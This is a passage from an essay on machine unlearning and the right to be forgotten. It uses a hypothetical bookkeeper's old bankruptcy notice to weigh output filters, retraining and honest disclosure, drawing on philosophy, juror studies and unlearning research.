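A third aim is control. Nicoletta Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, describes the right to be forgotten as a person's authority to decide when her past stops defining her present. The philosopher Rima Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, connects this with Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, the idea that every setting has norms about what information belongs there. A patient may show her doctor a rash, but the doctor shouldn't discuss it loudly when they meet in a shop. Likewise, Tessling's bankruptcy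 is appropriate to discuss with her bank, but it shouldn't come up when a client searches for a bookkeeper.

Erasure is a crude way to give her this control, because it removes the fact from every setting. A block that applies only in some settings would suit her better, and she could ask the developer to lift it if she ever wrote a memoir about the bakery. But the developer operates the block, so the control belongs to the developer unless she can have the block set, checked and lifted.

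Finally, she may object that the developer took the notice in the first place. A filter can't meet this objection, which concerns the training itself. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes such requests as attempts to take back borrowed data, and points out that data is hard to return once a model has trained on it. In his example, Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake, and Alice would much rather be paid for it than have it back. Payment might satisfy a publisher that was selling the text, but it may not satisfy Tessling, who never offered information about her bankruptcy for sale.

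Tessling's complaint about how the developer obtained the information is also weaker than some others. Basu compares the duty to forget with a rule in US courts that excludes evidence if the authorities violated the defendant's rights to get it. A developer that trained on stolen medical records would be in a similar position to those authorities. But the newspaper printed Tessling's notice lawfully, and anyone could read it. Basu's argument about permanence supports her better. People change, and a fact permanently attached to someone interferes with their ability to shape who they are and how they present themselves. That argument covers true and lawfully published facts, such as Costeja González's debts.

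These grounds justify only some demands to forget. Basu discusses Lila, a character in Elena Ferrante's *My Brilliant Friend* who wants to vanish without a trace, and argues that Lila can't demand that her best friend forget she ever existed. Tessling asks for much less, since she wants a company she has never dealt with to forget one old fact.

### If the harm comes from disclosure

The simplest argument for silence is that a fact does no harm if it never comes out and affects nothing. Basu similarly argues that if the notices about Costeja González had existed only in print, they would in time have been effectively forgotten without anyone needing to destroy them, because a curious person would have had to visit a library and search by hand.

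The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in an article also titled *Machine Unlearning*, places this in a "delete culture". For most of history, recording information took effort, so people had to decide what to save. Digital information accumulates by default, so they now have to decide what to remove. Floridi distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable so that nobody can get it back, from blocking it, which only makes it inaccessible to some people in some circumstances. In 2018 Britain's data regulator told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a privacy scandal, to delete the data it held. The court in the Costeja González case only made Google block the results, and anyone could get around the block with software that hides their location. Floridi, a former member of Google's advisory board, complains that researchers often misdescribe the right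 to be forgotten as a right to deletion.

Floridi still considers blocking second best for a chatbot. If someone asked about Costeja González's finances, the chatbot could refuse and cite the court's decision, but a cleverly worded prompt might get the answer anyway. He would prefer a model that didn't have the answer, and he imagined people one day claiming a "right to be unlearnt". Tests since 2023 give less reason to expect such a model from the unlearning methods that need less computation. They also count against his assumption that a trained model doesn't hold its data, since simply rounding the weights brought back long passages of novels.

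Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the goal is only to control outputs. They consider it insufficient when someone wants to remove the influence of training data, or when the result has to survive later changes to the model. Tessling's clients want to avoid exposure and don't care about training influence, so she only needs a block that will survive software updates.

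Basu's theory of belief seems to count against silence, because she argues that people can wrong one another by what they believe, even if they never say it. Her example is a mother who believes that her child has made poor use of a degree. Hearing the mother complain about it at a dinner party would hurt the child more, but Basu locates the wrong in the belief. If the same were true of models, a model that encoded the bankruptcy would wrong Tessling even if its outputs never mentioned it.

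The argument probably does not carry over to language models. Basu's account depends on relationships in which other people's views of us help to make us who we are. A pattern in a model's hidden state is not anyone's opinion of Tessling. If it wrongs her, it does so because of how the developer got the information or what someone may do with it, so her complaint is against those people.

In a footnote, Basu considers whether we would have a duty to forget something if we could remember it without letting it affect us. She allows that we might not, but replies that we would then already be treating it as forgotten. By that standard, a model counts as having forgotten the bankruptcy if it neither mentions it nor draws on it, so silence alone is not enough.

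### What people manage when someone asks them to forget

A defender of suppression can also point out that people never ask more than suppression of each other. A friend who promises to forget an embarrassing evening can't delete the memory. She can only stop mentioning it and try not to let it matter. Basu calls this siloing, which means keeping a memory separate so that it plays no part in one's reasoning. She distinguishes it from archival forgetting, in which an unimportant memory becomes hard to retrieve, and from no-trace forgetting, which is total erasure and probably impossible for people. She quotes a man with an extraordinarily detailed memory who has had to learn to forgive because he can't forget.

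Courts provide a test of siloing, because judges regularly tell jurors to disregard evidence they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. Jurors may have complied better when the judge gave a reason.

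The kind of evidence matters too. In *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026) ran online experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. A confession from an inadmissible wiretap strongly affected how guilty participants thought the defendant was, but they found no such effect for earlier convictions. They tried four ways of helping people ignore the evidence, and these reduced the bias but did not remove it. A past bankruptcy is more like a past conviction than a confession, so people might find it easier to disregard. But a lender has more reason than a juror to think that someone's history predicts their future behaviour.

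Jurors can also use forbidden evidence without appearing to. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which people read trial transcripts that included a wiretap. Those who read that the wiretap was illegal tended to vote like those who read that it was admissible. Only people who read that it was unreliable set it aside. In interviews, jurors often gave more weight to the other evidence and didn't necessarily realise the wiretap had swayed them. Anyone who checked only their stated reasons would miss its influence, just as they would miss the bankruptcy's influence on a lender's model that marks Tessling down without mentioning it.

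The effect also appears in civil cases. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported on research by the political scientist Jonathan Casper into lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. Jurors awarded punitive damages in 52% of cases when they learned that the search had turned up wrongdoing, compared with more than 65% when it had found nothing or they didn't know the result. A judge's order to disregard the result did not seem to help.

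*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) discusses two common explanations for why jurors may fail to disregard evidence when told to. Trying to suppress a thought while doing other demanding mental work can make the thought more prominent, and people may resist an order that limits their freedom to judge. In research from the 1950s, mock jurors awarded higher damages when a judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance than when they heard about the insurance without any objection. These psychological explanations may not apply to a language model.

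Sandberg and colleagues also tested a remedy with 624 participants in an invented murder trial, where the forbidden evidence was an old conviction. Some jurors got four measures on top of the usual instruction to disregard it: the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for raising the conviction, the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant, and jurors promised in advance to disregard such evidence and wrote advice for future jurors. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the added measures, a difference that was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test. The old conviction had no measurable effect on verdicts, so there was little influence for the measures to remove.

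Jurors who received the package convicted even less often than jurors who had never heard about the old conviction. The differences among the four groups were not significant overall, so this may be due to chance. If the effect is real, the package overcorrected, making jurors more lenient than they would have been had they never known of the conviction. Kaleem's blocked models overcorrected similarly, ranking a person's true birthplace far below the other cities. A lender's model that overcorrected would score Tessling higher than an identical applicant who had never gone bankrupt.

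The human comparison therefore supports silence less than it first seems to. It explains why we don't demand more of a friend, but it doesn't show that what a friend can manage is good enough when a loan or a prison sentence depends on it. Courts don't rely entirely on jurors' ability to disregard what they have heard. They try to rule on evidence before the jury hears it, and in bad cases a judge can declare a mistrial so that a new jury can hear the case. Sandberg and colleagues explain that the US Supreme Court generally accepts an instruction to disregard as a cure, but makes an exception for a co-defendant's confession because the risk is too great. A developer could similarly use a filter for most requests and reserve retraining, the equivalent of a mistrial, for facts that are both harmful and likely to get past a filter.

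### Files that courts destroy

We do ask for more than silence when the information is held in a file. Basu describes how the first juvenile courts in the United States destroyed young offenders' records so that the offenders could start adult life with a clean slate. Neighbours might still remember the offences, but the state no longer had them on file. Some courts seal records instead, which is closer to suppression because the file survives and the law restricts who may open it.

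Even destroying a file may achieve less than it seems to. Today a record of a juvenile arrest may go to the young person's school, social services and other agencies, each with its own rules. The school may have suspended the student and a public landlord may have evicted the family before the court expunges the record. Copies of a model spread similarly. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, point out that people still exchange old versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, although its developer, Stability AI, replaced them with a version trained on less explicit material. Neither a filter nor a retrained successor changes those copies.

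The owner of a language model can replace it, as a court can destroy a file, but nobody can remove one item from it as cleanly as a page from a folder. In that respect the model is like a juror's memory. How much Tessling may demand depends on whether the resemblance to a file or to a juror matters more.

### Impossible or only expensive

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi relies on this principle when he argues that a way of removing information must be feasible before anyone makes it an obligation. By this principle, if a developer can't erase one fact from a finished model, Tessling could demand at most silence.

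Aslam and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same principle. They distinguish three kinds of forgetting: never having known something (or losing it so completely that the result is the same), losing it imperfectly, and still knowing it but not acting on it. It would be unreasonable to demand the first kind from a friend, because nobody can retrain a human mind. But developers can retrain models, so Aslam and colleagues argue that developers may sometimes have a duty to do so.

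Aslam and colleagues' main example is again Stable Diffusion. For version 2.0, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, but it did not remove the work of artists who had objected to its use. They conclude that the company could have given the artists exact forgetting and chose not to. This is fair for a new version, but it doesn't show that a developer can retrain each time someone asks. The example does suggest that a developer that claims it can't remove something may mean that it can't yet, or that it doesn't consider the reason good enough.

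If a developer retrained a large model for one bookkeeper, other users would pay higher prices, and if it used a cheaper method, they might get a worse model. But requests can share a retraining run. If a run costs 39 million dollars and serves 1,000 people, that is 39,000 dollars each. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the main extra cost is finding and removing the documents. Cost is therefore a good reason to accept silence until the next model, but not to accept it permanently.

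A developer also can't excuse itself by pointing to a difficulty it created, just as someone who has spent borrowed money still owes it. Aslam and colleagues compare research on unlearning to building fire extinguishers while neglecting to prevent fires. Floridi worries that good unlearning methods would encourage companies to train on everything first and remove things later, much as he thinks social media companies collected first and blocked later. A filter takes even less work than unlearning, so it makes training on everything first more tempting.

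Basu is sceptical of the appeal to "ought implies can". We routinely hold people responsible for beliefs and memories that they can't change at will, and they usually have some indirect control, for example over what they dwell on. A developer has much more indirect control, because before training it can decide which pages to copy and whether to keep a record of where they came from.

### Who can lift the silence

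Whoever holds a model can remove its filter. Tessling may trust the present developer, but another company could buy it, a new manager could change the policy, or someone could steal the weights. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the silence fails. Over 20 years the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 46\%.$$

Over two years it is only about 6%, so the figure depends heavily on how long the model exists and whether the developer destroys the weights when it retires the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't promise that the people who downloaded them will destroy their copies.

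Aslam and colleagues argue that silence can be inadequate even if a model never reveals what it has retained. They imagine a state that collects detailed information about where its citizens go and gives them the most convincing assurances that it will never use or share the information. Citizens could still complain that the state should not have the information at all.

This example may appeal to us partly because we doubt the assurances, which is hard to avoid when real governments break promises. Its appeal also comes from the state's power and the privacy we expect for our movements. Neither applies to a newspaper notice that a company copied along with billions of other pages. The comparison is much better for a model trained on private messages or medical records, which the person had good reason to expect the developer would never have.

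Reversibility also has uses, and Floridi counts it among the advantages of blocking. The developer may have granted a request from an impostor, or blocked the wrong Nora Tessling. Tessling herself might stand for election as town treasurer, which would give voters a reason to ask about her finances. The developer should be able to lift a block in such cases, but not whenever it is convenient. A binding commitment to lift it only at her request or on a court's order would answer much of the objection, at least for a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

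### Data that stays in service

Silence helps least when someone objects to the use of her work in training. GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes computer code, learned from public code, some of it under licences with conditions on reuse. Users found that it could produce code nearly identical to existing work. Aslam and colleagues recount that Microsoft and GitHub responded with a filter that blocks exact matches with public code, while the model kept the patterns it had learned. The filter helps a programmer who objects to unattributed copies, but not one who objects that her work improved a commercial product without her permission.

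Yoon and colleagues' standard would also require the model to lose any skill it gained from her code. Developers usually want to keep such skills, perhaps for good reasons, but developers who keep them can't claim to have undone the taking of her code.

A model learns almost nothing from one bankruptcy notice, so Tessling can't claim that the developer is still profiting much from hers. But the same is true of nearly every page in the training data, and together those pages make the model valuable. If people couldn't object because their contributions were tiny, a developer would be free to take from everyone. Tessling can reasonably ask the developer not to use the notice again. The developer can meet that request by leaving the notice out of the next model's training data, but not by adding a filter.

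### The public's interest in remembering

Other people may have a claim on the memory. Basu says that stronger reasons can override the duty to forget. Her example is whistleblowing, in which the public's right to learn about misconduct can outweigh the privacy of the person who committed it. She adds that some crimes should perhaps stay on record forever, even when a juvenile committed them, and that remembering can help to correct past injustices.

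Floridi, like Aslam and colleagues, worries about misuse by the powerful. He fears that an autocrat could use unlearning to erase inconvenient facts, and recalls *damnatio memoriae*, the practice of punishing people by removing them from the historical record. A filter would serve a censor nearly as well, since most users see only a model's answers, but it leaves more for a later investigator to find. Basu notes that historians study gaps in the record to work out whom someone tried to erase. ChatGPT's users did something similar when they discovered that it could not output "David Mayer".

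These worries carry little weight against Tessling's demand. She has no public role, and the bankruptcy is 17 years old. Basu points out that outdated evidence about a person is less predictive of who she is now and can mislead us. The notice also survives in the newspaper's archive, so removing it from a model doesn't remove it from the historical record. The archive argument would be weaker if people came to consult only chatbots.

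Aslam and colleagues describe an invented case in which anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts later disappear from the web, but a language model has already learned to connect his unusual name with the accusation. The public has almost no interest in remembering a false claim, and a filter would leave what may be its last copy inside the model. Dorian therefore has a stronger case for removal than Tessling does, although the developer has the same tools in both cases.

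### What an honest promise would say

Suppose the developer adds a filter and writes to Tessling, "We have deleted your data." She would have no reason to ask about the next model, or to wonder why a lender turned her down. The letter would harm her even if the filter never failed, because it would lead her to stop protecting herself. Tessling asked for the fact to leave the model, and unlike the developer, she can't check whether it did. The developer therefore can't excuse the letter by saying that people use "delete" loosely and that a deleted computer file is often recoverable.

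Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers openly state which of the three kinds of forgetting they aim for and what purpose justifies the choice. A developer that offers less than exact forgetting should explain why the stronger kind would be too burdensome in that case. They also want regulators to decide which kind to require based on how sensitive the data are, what harm they could do and which rights are at stake. They leave open how thorough the weaker kinds must be. Liu's survey suggests a partial answer, since he would judge attempts to correct a model's behaviour more leniently than attempts to give data back.

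For Tessling, an honest letter might read:

> Our chatbot should no longer tell users about your 2009 bankruptcy. We have added a filter that blocks such answers. It passed our tests, but it may miss some wordings. The model may still contain the information, and we have not tested whether the information affects other uses of the model, such as credit scoring. We will exclude every copy of the bankruptcy notice that we can find from the training data for our next model. We expect to release that model in the spring and will then destroy the current one. The filter needs your name and town to work, so we have to keep them on a list until then. We will lift the block only if you ask us to or a court orders it.

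The developer may not like to admit so much, and some recipients will ask for more when they read the admission. That is a reason to send it, since they can't object to a limit they don't know about. A developer that retrains should be just as careful about what it promises. It can say that it trained the new chatbot without the copies it found, but not that the chatbot will never mention the bankruptcy.

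The letter must also fit the request. Aslam and colleagues warn that carrying out a technical procedure can become a substitute for taking people's rights seriously, and a standard letter could easily become part of such a procedure. The filter may be all Tessling needs if she is mainly worried about clients, but if she is about to apply for a mortgage, the developer should run the missing test before it writes to her.
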